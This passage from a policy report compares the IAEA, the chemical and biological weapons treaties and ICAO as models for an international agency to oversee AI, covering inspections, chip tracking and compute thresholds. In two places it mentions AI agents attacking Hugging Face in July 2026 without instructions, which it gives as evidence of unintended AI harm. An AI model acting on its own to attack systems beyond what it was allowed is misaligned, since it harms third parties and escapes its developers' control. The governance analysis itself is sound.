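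Meanwhile, the agency had been asking Iran since 2018 to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities.

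The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but nobody outside Iran can say how much of the enriched uranium survived or where all of it is. The agency has said it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. It does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared that plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due to visit the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but the attacks prevented the visit.

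Inspectors left the country by the end of that month. By November 2025 they were back at many of the undamaged facilities, the director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA, 2025). Another war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear sites. In June, after Iran and the United States had signed a memorandum on ending the war, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Five months later they had hardly begun. In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

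The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times before doing so on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the step "an exercise in futility", because either country can veto sanctions. The same procedure led to sanctions in 2006 because all five permanent members then agreed that Iran should be under pressure.

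Iran says that the strikes have made safe access impossible. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued on 29 November that the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors have been ready for a long time and that no technical obstacle remains. The agency said in a report of 13 November that it could not rule out that declared material had gone to other uses, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This means that the agency knows less about Iran's most dangerous material than it did before the strikes, but it is not evidence that Iran has diverted any.

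### Did the treaty slow the spread of the bomb?

Iran's case supports a wider complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against a similar treaty for AI on the grounds that American power did far more than "clever technical treaties" to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Five states had nuclear weapons when the treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan, and most American allies did without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them.

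The count is less damaging than it looks, because North Korea is the only state that joined the treaty, cheated and ended up with nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty took effect in 1970. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Far fewer did, and nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the treaty, but the article is probably right that American protection mattered a great deal. The treaty also worked together with that protection, because a country such as South Korea or West Germany could more safely give up the bomb if inspectors were checking its neighbours. No government has offered others a comparable guarantee for AI, such as a promise to defend them against attacks by the kinds of AI systems they had agreed not to build.

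### The argument over the analogy

Afina and Lewis think the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, whereas in June 2023 they saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. Nuclear material also leaves traces that inspectors can measure, while AI is software with many ordinary uses, and companies release some of it for anyone to download. Afina and Lewis would prefer a body like the climate panel, which would assess the evidence, or one like the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body that revises technical rules at regular conferences.

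The point about evidence is now dated, because in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, AI agents did real damage without instructions, though nothing like the damage at Hiroshima. Röhrlich also doubts that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders that they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after the bombings, which supports her view.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI and nuclear weapons differ in strategic value. Even one old-fashioned atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world, so it makes sense to draw a line between having one and not having one. An AI model, by contrast, is useful in proportion to how good it is. The article acknowledges that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might one day change this. If it does not, an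 agency would have trouble defining what it was supposed to prevent.

Röhrlich answers that the technology never determined the nuclear line either. She writes that most nuclear crises were about where to draw it, and that governments settled this through political, legal and technical negotiation. In Iran, for example, the same kind of machine can enrich uranium to 3.67% or 60%, and the 3.67% limit in the 2015 deal was a number that diplomats could agree on. Governments could likewise agree on capability thresholds for AI. But tests of an AI model's abilities are much less exact than inspectors' measurements of enrichment in a uranium sample, and they may miss a dangerous ability.

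Hatz reviewed 43 works and found that researchers use nuclear history for more than designing an IAEA for AI. Some study the first years after the discovery of fission, while others study deterrence and rivalry between states, international institutions, or safety rules within a country. Around ten discuss the IAEA as a model, and most analyses of the idea stress its limits, citing the agency's trouble with enforcement and the speed of AI development. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes bold proposals respectable enough to discuss.

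This is a fair argument for studying nuclear history but a weaker one for copying nuclear institutions. Hatz also included only works that draw on the nuclear case in some depth and make recommendations for AI. Researchers who think the case has nothing to teach would rarely write such a work, so the sample leans towards those who find it useful.

### Chips in place of uranium

The strongest argument for an IAEA for AI is that inspectors would have physical things to count. Belfield accepts that a finished model is intangible but points out that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. The supply chain for advanced chips also has fewer manufacturers than the one for nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps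 in making AI chips have between one and three. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage notes that nine countries already have nuclear weapons, whereas one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC needs.

Suppose a company trains a model with 5×10^26 operations (FLOP) on 100,000 chips, each doing an effective 4×10^14 operations per second. Together the chips do 4×10^19 operations per second, so training takes 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. The site would draw well over 100 megawatts of electricity. Inspectors with a register of large data centres would know where it was and have almost five months to visit.

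The difficulty comes later, as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, a company can reach the same ability after three years with 1/27 of the computation, or about 1.9×10^25 operations. The original 100,000 chips could do that in a little over five days, and about 3,700 of them could do it in 145 days. By contrast, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has hardly changed in decades, so the IAEA has been able to keep nearly the same standard.

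The smaller run would also be hard to find in the accounts. The data centre could do about 1.3×10^27 operations in a year, so the run would use only 1.5% of its annual capacity. An inspector who could account for the site's work to within 1 or 2% might miss it, just as the inspector at the plutonium plant might miss enough plutonium for ten bombs.

Belfield wants extra scrutiny for training runs above 10^26 operations and expects governments to raise that threshold over time, so that it affects only a few very large companies. A rising threshold works for following the frontier but not for controlling a particular dangerous ability, because at a threefold improvement each year, the run in the example would drop below 10^26 after about a year and a half. To control that ability, governments would have to lower the threshold, which would bring in more companies every year. Brundage thinks that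 following the ten largest data centres may be quite feasible, but that following the top 100 would be much harder and the top 1,000 harder still. Belfield says his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for large data centres.

AI Frontiers raises two further problems with chips. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips into China despite American export controls, and the industry's concentration in a few companies may not last, since China has a strong incentive to build its own. Belfield's answer to smuggling would be a registry in which every advanced chip has its own number, with records of each owner and random audits. This might reveal theft, as seals do for plutonium, but it could not undo what happens after training. In work that Hatz reviews, Sastry and colleagues, who favour hardware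 controls, note that a company can release a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. They add that nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to this. Once others have a copy, they can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

Tracking chips can therefore do part of what tracking uranium does. It can show who is able to train the largest models. New abilities usually appear first in large models, so an agency that monitored the largest sites would probably have some warning before smaller groups could develop the same abilities. AI Frontiers, though sceptical, accepts that export controls gain time. The warning might last a few years, whereas controls on plutonium and enriched uranium have held back some countries for decades.

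Such an agency would need access as well as a list of chips. Krawec gives a hardware inventory, the closest equivalent of the nuclear inventory listing, a low feasibility rating at present because it requires an authority that can compel companies to report. A public database of AI developments needs nobody's permission and could start soon, but it would contain only what companies had already made public. To get companies and governments to accept more than this, Belfield suggests a new version of the nuclear bargain, in which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. This would give importers a strong reason to join, but it would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on China if it learns to make its own.

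Even full access would leave a gap, which Brundage calls the "last mile", between knowing what a country or company has and knowing what it has decided to do with it. In 2025 inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium, but the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. An AI inspector might likewise know every chip in a building and miss that the company had switched off a safety measure that was slowing its research. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which would have left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, though others could take months. Monthly or yearly inspections like those for nuclear sites would come too late for the fast changes, so an agency would need to monitor continuously from inside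 the data centre, probably with AI systems of its own.

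## The chemical and biological weapons conventions

The treaties against chemical and biological weapons have nearly the same aim, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 largely trust one another to comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors routinely visit privately owned factories, which makes the OPCW the closest existing model for an agency that would inspect AI developers.

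### Why there are two treaties

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. The next year President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use, and governments saw less need for inspections against a weapon that few generals wanted. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors anyway. Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention less than three years after Britain submitted a draft.

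A ban on chemical weapons took two more decades, because the United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tonnes. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s made a ban more urgent, and in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle of short-notice inspections. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, so the chemical treaty dates from a short period around the end of the Cold War when the great powers were willing to let inspectors in. An AI agency would have to start in a less favourable period, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

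### A ban on purposes

Under the chemical treaty, any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the "general-purpose criterion". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and policing. Chlorine is lawful for treating water, for example, but becomes a chemical weapon if someone puts it in a bomb. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The biological treaty has a similar rule.

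Inspectors cannot check what every chemical is used for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, or "schedules", of the chemicals they watch most closely.

| List | Example | Ordinary use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none outside research and medicine | At most 1 tonne in any country |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Companies report above 1 tonne a year; inspections above 10 tonnes |
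| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Companies report above 30 tonnes a year; inspections above 200 tonnes |

Large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals also have to report, because many of them could switch to making more dangerous ones. Chlorine is not on any of the lists, and its production is not routinely inspected, because industry makes tens of millions of tonnes of it a year. The Syrian air force later exploited this gap by using chlorine as a weapon.

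Governments can change the lists without renegotiating the treaty, but they have rarely done so. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Members agreed to put Novichoks on Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. Before then, Novichoks were already illegal as weapons, but companies and laboratories did not have to report them.

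### How inspectors visit a private factory

Each member state must pass laws that bind its own companies. A national office collects the companies' reports and sends them to The Hague every year, and the OPCW then chooses which plants to visit. A plant handling Schedule 2 chemicals gets 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the notice is five days and the visit normally lasts one day. Inspectors compare the equipment and production records with what the company declared, and check for Schedule 1 chemicals.

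A chemical company's recipes may be worth more than its buildings, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention took care to protect trade secrets. For the more sensitive plants, the OPCW and the government agree in advance which areas and records inspectors may see. Inspectors usually analyse samples on site. Their software can check a sample against a library limited to chemicals relevant to the treaty and hide everything else, so inspectors learn whether a banned substance is present but little about how the company makes its products. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and the OPCW's director-general can waive their legal immunity if they commit a serious breach.

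In the years before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. About 5,000 plants were open to inspection, so an average plant could expect a visit about once every twenty years, though inspectors went to the riskiest ones far more often. Inspections this sparse still discourage a government from using a declared factory for weapons, but a government that wants a secret arsenal can build a plant and not declare it, as Iraq did with uranium enrichment. Better analysis may help a little. According to osint4cbrne, in *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a March 2026 report on artificial intelligence by scientific advisers to the OPCW (2026) found that AI could help sift declarations and corroborate reports of attacks.

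### Why the chemical industry helped

Chemical companies took part in the negotiations, let governments try out inspections at their plants and publicly supported a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989. They earned almost nothing from weapons, which could ruin their reputation because the press had recently reported that Western firms had supplied Iraq and Libya with materials and equipment. They also expected to be inspected whether or not they helped, and preferred rules written by people who knew how a chemical plant worked.

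Trade gave them another reason, because from 2000 companies in member states could no longer buy Schedule 2 chemicals from non-members or sell to them. When the US Senate hesitated over the treaty in 1997, American manufacturers warned that staying out could cost them as much as $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Fear of exclusion helped to bring in the United States, which had the world's largest chemical industry, although it had also taken a leading part in the negotiations.

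### The inspection nobody asked for

Under the treaty's boldest provision, the "challenge inspection", any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the OPCW can launch the inspection at 12 hours' notice and that the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. To protect itself, the accused state can cover equipment, log off computers and negotiate over what inspectors see, and up to four and a half days may pass between their arrival in the country and their entry to the site.

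No government requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. A request might force the accuser to reveal how it knew where to look, and a search that found nothing would seem to clear the suspect. The accused state could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm what the poison was, but did not ask it to search a Russian laboratory.

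An AI agency could easily end up with a similar power that governments praise and never use. If inspectors could visit an AI company only after one government had accused another, most governments would hold back to avoid damaging diplomatic relations. It would probably be better if the agency's own staff chose the sites, as happens in routine chemical inspections, and every large developer expected to be inspected.

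### What the OPCW has achieved

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents between them. The United States destroyed the last of these in Kentucky in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline, and OPCW inspectors verified the work. The treaty has 193 members. Swissinfo's *Swiss becomes first woman to head chemical weapons body* lists the four countries outside it as Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have not signed, and Israel, which has signed but not ratified. The OPCW has around 500 staff and a budget of about 80 million euros a year, which is very little by the standards of the AI industry.

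The figure of 72,304 tonnes includes only what governments chose to declare, and Syria did not declare everything.

### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks it agreed with Russia, Syria's main ally, that Syria would join the treaty and give up its chemical weapons. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes, and ships had removed all of it from the country by June 2014, in the middle of a civil war. The OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013, while the operation was still under way. The operation succeeded, but it depended on a military threat and an agreement between Washington and Moscow, neither of which the OPCW could have produced.

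Syrian forces continued to use chlorine, and in April 2017 they used sarin against the town of Khan Shaykhun, which meant that the government had kept or rebuilt part of its stock. At first, OPCW investigators could say only whether a chemical weapon had been used, while a joint team with the UN named those responsible. Russia vetoed the joint team's renewal in the Security Council in November 2017. The following June, more than two thirds of the states voting at an OPCW conference gave the organisation its own power to name attackers. Russia had no veto there, so it could not block the decision.

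Those investigators work slowly. In their fifth report, they blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack that injured 35 people in Kafr Zita in October 2016, according to The Syrian Observer's *Syria Advances in Eradicating the Chemical Weapons Legacy and Deepening International Cooperation*. The finding came about nine years after the attack.

The punishment was also slow. In April 2021, nearly eight years after Ghouta, members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. Harsher measures needed the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria, as Wasil notes. The suspension was a very minor penalty for a government fighting for survival, and there is no sign that it changed Assad's behaviour.

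Inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and information given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. Inspectors had worked in Syria for over a decade without being able to determine whether they were. The new government has opened sites and handed over more than 10,000 documents. It has also made mistakes, such as letting workers dismantle 75 suspect cylinders for scrap before inspectors could examine them.

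In August 2026 Syria and the OPCW destroyed 42 munitions. Members have now restored Syria's rights, which Britain welcomed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, called the progress "successful multilateralism in action", according to the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*. That is partly fair, but a revolution made this progress possible. The remaining work also needs money, and Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

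### Russia

Britain accuses Russia of using Novichok in Salisbury and against opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, and says it is highly likely that Russia killed Navalny with another toxin in 2024. Russia denies such charges. In Ukraine, the main accusation concerns tear gas and similar riot control agents, which the treaty lets police use but bans as a method of warfare. Ukraine published a national investigation in November 2026 that blamed Russian forces. The British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* says the OPCW's staff confirmed that the investigation's methods met OPCW standards. Britain wants the OPCW itself to identify those responsible.

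Even if it does, there may be few consequences. The OPCW is "neither a court nor a prosecutor", in Swissinfo's words, and it sends its reports to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Other members have responded in milder ways. They voted Russia off the Executive Council in November 2023, and the United States and its allies have imposed their own sanctions. Russia remains a party to the treaty.

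### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and does not oblige its members to declare their laboratories. A government that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Since 1987 members have promised to exchange yearly reports on laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many never send one.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it almost at once. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes presented as a civilian drug and vaccine business. At its height, the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth,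 but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the site. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Wasil and colleagues take the case as evidence of what happens when a treaty relies on self-reporting.

Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet biological weapons program quickly. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and had an answer for every question. UN inspectors in Iraq after the Gulf War had far greater powers, yet they took four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. They succeeded largely by adding up its imports, which included about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria in laboratories, many times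 what its hospitals could have used. The inspectors had found no weapons, but they could trace the supplies, which is an encouraging precedent for tracking AI development through chips.

### Why the United States said no in 2001

Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators in Geneva drafted a protocol that would have given the Biological Weapons Convention its own inspectorate. Governments would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories. Inspectors would have made random visits and could have investigated a suspicious site or outbreak on request. In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft, even with further changes. The talks collapsed because they required consensus.

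The American government thought that cheating would be too easy. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine one week can grow anthrax the next, and a technician can clean it before an inspector arrives. Counting material, as the IAEA does with plutonium, is also of little use when the material multiplies. Twenty doublings would in principle turn a gram of bacteria into a tonne, so accounting for all but a gram would not rule out a large stockpile. Inspectors could visit only a few of the many suitable laboratories in hospitals, universities, breweries and drug companies, and the government feared that a clean report would give false confidence.

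The United States also feared that inspections would expose secrets. Visits to biodefence laboratories might show an enemy which diseases American troops had no protection against, and drug companies worried about their research. The chemical treaty had already dealt with commercial secrets, but biotechnology firms had more to lose, since a visitor who stole a few cells of a valuable strain could grow more. Supporters of the protocol replied that no inspection system catches everyone and that a programme on the Soviet scale would have been very hard to hide from regular visitors. Both sides were probably right, since inspections would have made a large state programme riskier but done almost nothing about a small one.

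Since 2006 members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had a small support unit in Geneva, which started with three staff and gained a fourth post after a review conference in 2022. It organises meetings and collects members' yearly reports. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. More than a year later, the treaty's 189 members still have no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

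### Which treaty AI resembles

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü's career supports this argument up to a point. Under him, the OPCW oversaw the removal of Syria's declared stockpile, but the Syrian government then continued to use chemical weapons. In an earlier statement published by The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson rejected voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries as insufficient and called for binding global rules. But the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty even though it was binding. Binding rules on AI would also need inspectors to work, so it matters whether AI can be inspected more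 like chemical plants or more like biological laboratories.

During training, frontier AI resembles chemistry more than biology, because a few private firms do the work at large sites. If the OPCW's 241 yearly visits went to the 20 largest AI data centres, inspectors would visit each about once a month. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) names the Chemical Weapons Convention among its models for limiting the compute available to any one developer. The proposed limits would exempt small users, much as the tonnage thresholds in the convention's schedules do.

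Chemical inspectors' methods for protecting secrets would also work fairly well for AI. An agency could run its tests on the company's own machines and take away only the scores, much as the chemical inspectors' software reports only banned substances. A leak would do more harm, though, because stolen model weights are a finished product, while someone who steals a chemical recipe still has to build a factory.

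Once a model has been stolen or openly released, AI looks much more like biology, because nobody can visit every computer that might run a copy. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The history of the biological treaty supports this view if the agreement is supposed to catch a small group with a downloaded model, but much less if it covers the few companies that train such models and inspectors arrive before release. An agency would therefore have to do most of its work at those companies, before they release their models.

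Uppsala University (2026) argues that chemical inspectors have an easier task, since sarin has no civilian use while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The contrast holds for Schedule 1 but not for the rest of the treaty, since phosgene and chlorine have many civilian uses. Chemical inspectors cope with this partly because quantity is a clue to purpose. They would question an ink maker that held fifty times the thiodiglycol it needed, for example. The amount of compute behind a model is a rough guide to its capability but gives hardly any evidence of what its owner wants it for. An AI inspector would therefore have to judge whether an ability is dangerous in itself, and could not settle that by consulting a list of substances.

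Hiring people able to make that judgement would be expensive. Uppsala University estimates that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. It adds that the OPCW loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years. It also estimates that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, and the OPCW's members took longer than that to add one family of nerve agents to the convention's list of controlled chemicals.

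The companies' interests also differ. Chemical firms could support a ban because they did not sell the banned product, and inspectors mostly confirmed that the firms were making plastics or dyes. A frontier AI company's main product is what an agency would want to examine and perhaps delay. Some AI companies say they would accept outside evaluators, but none has yet been subject to an international inspectorate that could delay its best model. Belfield's plan to tie chip imports to certified AI rules, which resembles the trade rule for Schedule 2 chemicals, might persuade some of the other companies.

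Neither treaty deals with harm that nobody intended. The general-purpose criterion works because a chemical does nothing until someone decides to use it. OpenAI did not plan its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so a ban on hostile purposes would not have covered it. Rules for AI would also have to cover carelessness, including how well a company contains a model during tests, whatever it plans to use the model for later.

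## The International Civil Aviation Organization

International aviation rules deal mainly with accidents, which the weapons treaties leave out. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN specialised agency in Montreal with 193 member states, writes these rules as standards for national regulators to enforce. It cannot license an airline, fine a manufacturer or ground an aircraft, but its rules allow a Kenyan airliner to land in Paris without French engineers having to approve its design first.

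### The Chicago conference

In November 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to agree on rules for flying after the war. The United States led the world in aircraft production and wanted "freedom in the air", with airlines competing for routes. Britain feared that American airlines would take most of the traffic, so it asked for "order in the air", under an international authority that would allocate routes and regulate fares. The two governments never really settled this disagreement, according to Regroup Playbook, published by the UN Foundation, a private organisation that supports the UN. Countries have mostly traded landing rights in bilateral deals ever since.

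In the subcommittees, meanwhile, delegates agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences, where no country stood to lose much business. They could build on pre-war agreements, and they signed the Chicago Convention on 7 December, after five weeks of talks. ICAO formally began work in April 1947. Its Council adopted the first air traffic rules in 1948, although Siegele, in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, wrote that the organisation held decades of discussions before it began to set them.

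The Soviet Union did not attend the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970. Its absence did little harm because few Soviet airliners flew to the West and few Western ones crossed Soviet territory. It would be harder to start an AI agency without the United States or China.

### How a rule reaches an aircraft

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (UK Foreign Office, 1953) gives every state "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. No airline may run a scheduled service into a country without that country's permission. The Convention applies only to civil aircraft, not to military, customs or police aircraft.

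ICAO calls its rules Standards and Recommended Practices and publishes them in 19 annexes to the Convention. Members must either meet a standard or report that they do not, while a recommended practice is advice. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies on institutions that might serve as models for AI, describes how experts from governments and industry draft the rules together. A technical commission reviews each draft, and the Council, made up of 36 states elected by the full membership, adopts it by a two-thirds vote. The rule then takes effect unless a majority of all members object. No parliament has to ratify it, and the process usually takes about two years.

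A state that cannot or will not meet a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, within 60 days if the standard has been amended, and ICAO informs the other members. This right to differ weakens standards but also makes them easier to adopt, since a government that dislikes one does not have to block it for everybody.

National regulators certify aircraft, crews and airlines. The manufacturer's home country approves the design of a new aircraft type. The country that registers an individual aircraft certifies that it is fit to fly, and the airline's home country checks how the airline trains its crews and maintains its fleet. Other members must recognise an aircraft's certificate and its pilots' licences if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft falls short of a standard, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft needs permission from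 every country it enters.

Countries control access to their airspace, so they can enforce standards that ICAO cannot. Officials may search a foreign aircraft when it lands and inspect its papers. Since 1992 the United States has assessed other countries' regulators and barred airlines from starting new services if their home regulator fails. The European Union has kept a list of banned airlines since 2006.

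In 2015, ICAO auditors found that Thailand's regulator had licensed airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO issued a public warning in June, and the United States barred new Thai services in December. Thailand overhauled its regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017.

The same pressure had much less effect on Russia. After Western sanctions ended the leases on hundreds of foreign-owned airliners in 2022, Russia put them on its own register while many were still registered in other countries, which the Convention forbids. ICAO issued a safety warning, and Russia lost its Council seat at the next election, but the aircraft kept flying inside Russia. Exclusion works on a country that needs access to foreign airports, and Russia had already lost most of that access.

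### Auditing the regulators

For its first half-century, ICAO had no regular way to check whether members applied its standards. Accidents rose in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and in 1999 ICAO began compulsory audits of every state. It audits national regulators, which in turn oversee the airlines. Some proposals for AI would copy this by certifying countries rather than companies.

Auditors work from a list of standard questions, which had 790 questions in the edition ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. They ask, for instance, whether a state has an aviation law, enough trained inspectors and a procedure for punishing airlines that ignore warnings. The state's score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is the share of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. Every question counts equally towards the overall score, so a state can score fairly well despite a serious gap. But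 ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

That example is close to the real average. In ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, the mean score for 159 states rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. ICAO's target is 75%, according to allAfrica's *Central Africa*. States score higher on having an aviation law, where they average 78%, than on resolving the safety problems they find, where they average 57%. The average for resolving problems is 70% in Europe and the North Atlantic and 36% in West and Central Africa. About 45% of states do not make sure they can recruit and keep enough qualified staff, partly because airlines pay more.

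Audits do not reliably improve a state's safety oversight. When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 states had improved, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had got worse, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the net gain of about five points as a sign that the programme works. It may be, but a regulator's score can fall by 15 points when a few experienced people leave.

Anyone can look up a country's score in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. The audits are more than advice because other governments can use the published scores to decide which countries' airlines to admit. An AI agency with similar powers could publish how well each country supervises its AI developers without inspecting any models itself.

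### How much safer, and why

Flying has become far safer. Worldwide, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, compared with one for every 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. In 2025 airlines carried nearly five billion passengers, and ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* counts 85 accidents, or 2.2 per million departures. Four of them killed 387 people, including 260 in the June crash of an Air India Boeing 787.

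A single year's accident rate is weak evidence of a trend, because the rate varies from year to year. ICAO (2025) reported 1.87 accidents per million flights in 2023 and 2.56 in 2024. The airlines' association, IATA (2026), reported 1.32 for 2025, but it counts accidents by different criteria, so its figure is not directly comparable with ICAO's.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* credits this record to governments' decision to build aviation together from 1944. Common standards surely helped, since pilots and controllers from different countries could not work safely together without shared procedures. But better engines, flight simulators, and instruments that warn pilots of high ground or other aircraft also helped. Nobody can say how many accidents there would have been without ICAO.

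The effect of the audits is easier to test because they have a starting date. ICAO applied the lowest fatal accident rate between 1975 and 1999 to the traffic of later years and found far fewer accidents than that rate would have produced. This comparison assumes that safety would have stopped improving without the audits, which is unlikely. The risk per boarding halved roughly every ten or eleven years before the audits began and has halved about every eight years since. The audits may have contributed to the faster pace, but most of the fall in risk would probably have happened anyway. ICAO also credits new technology and other safety measures.

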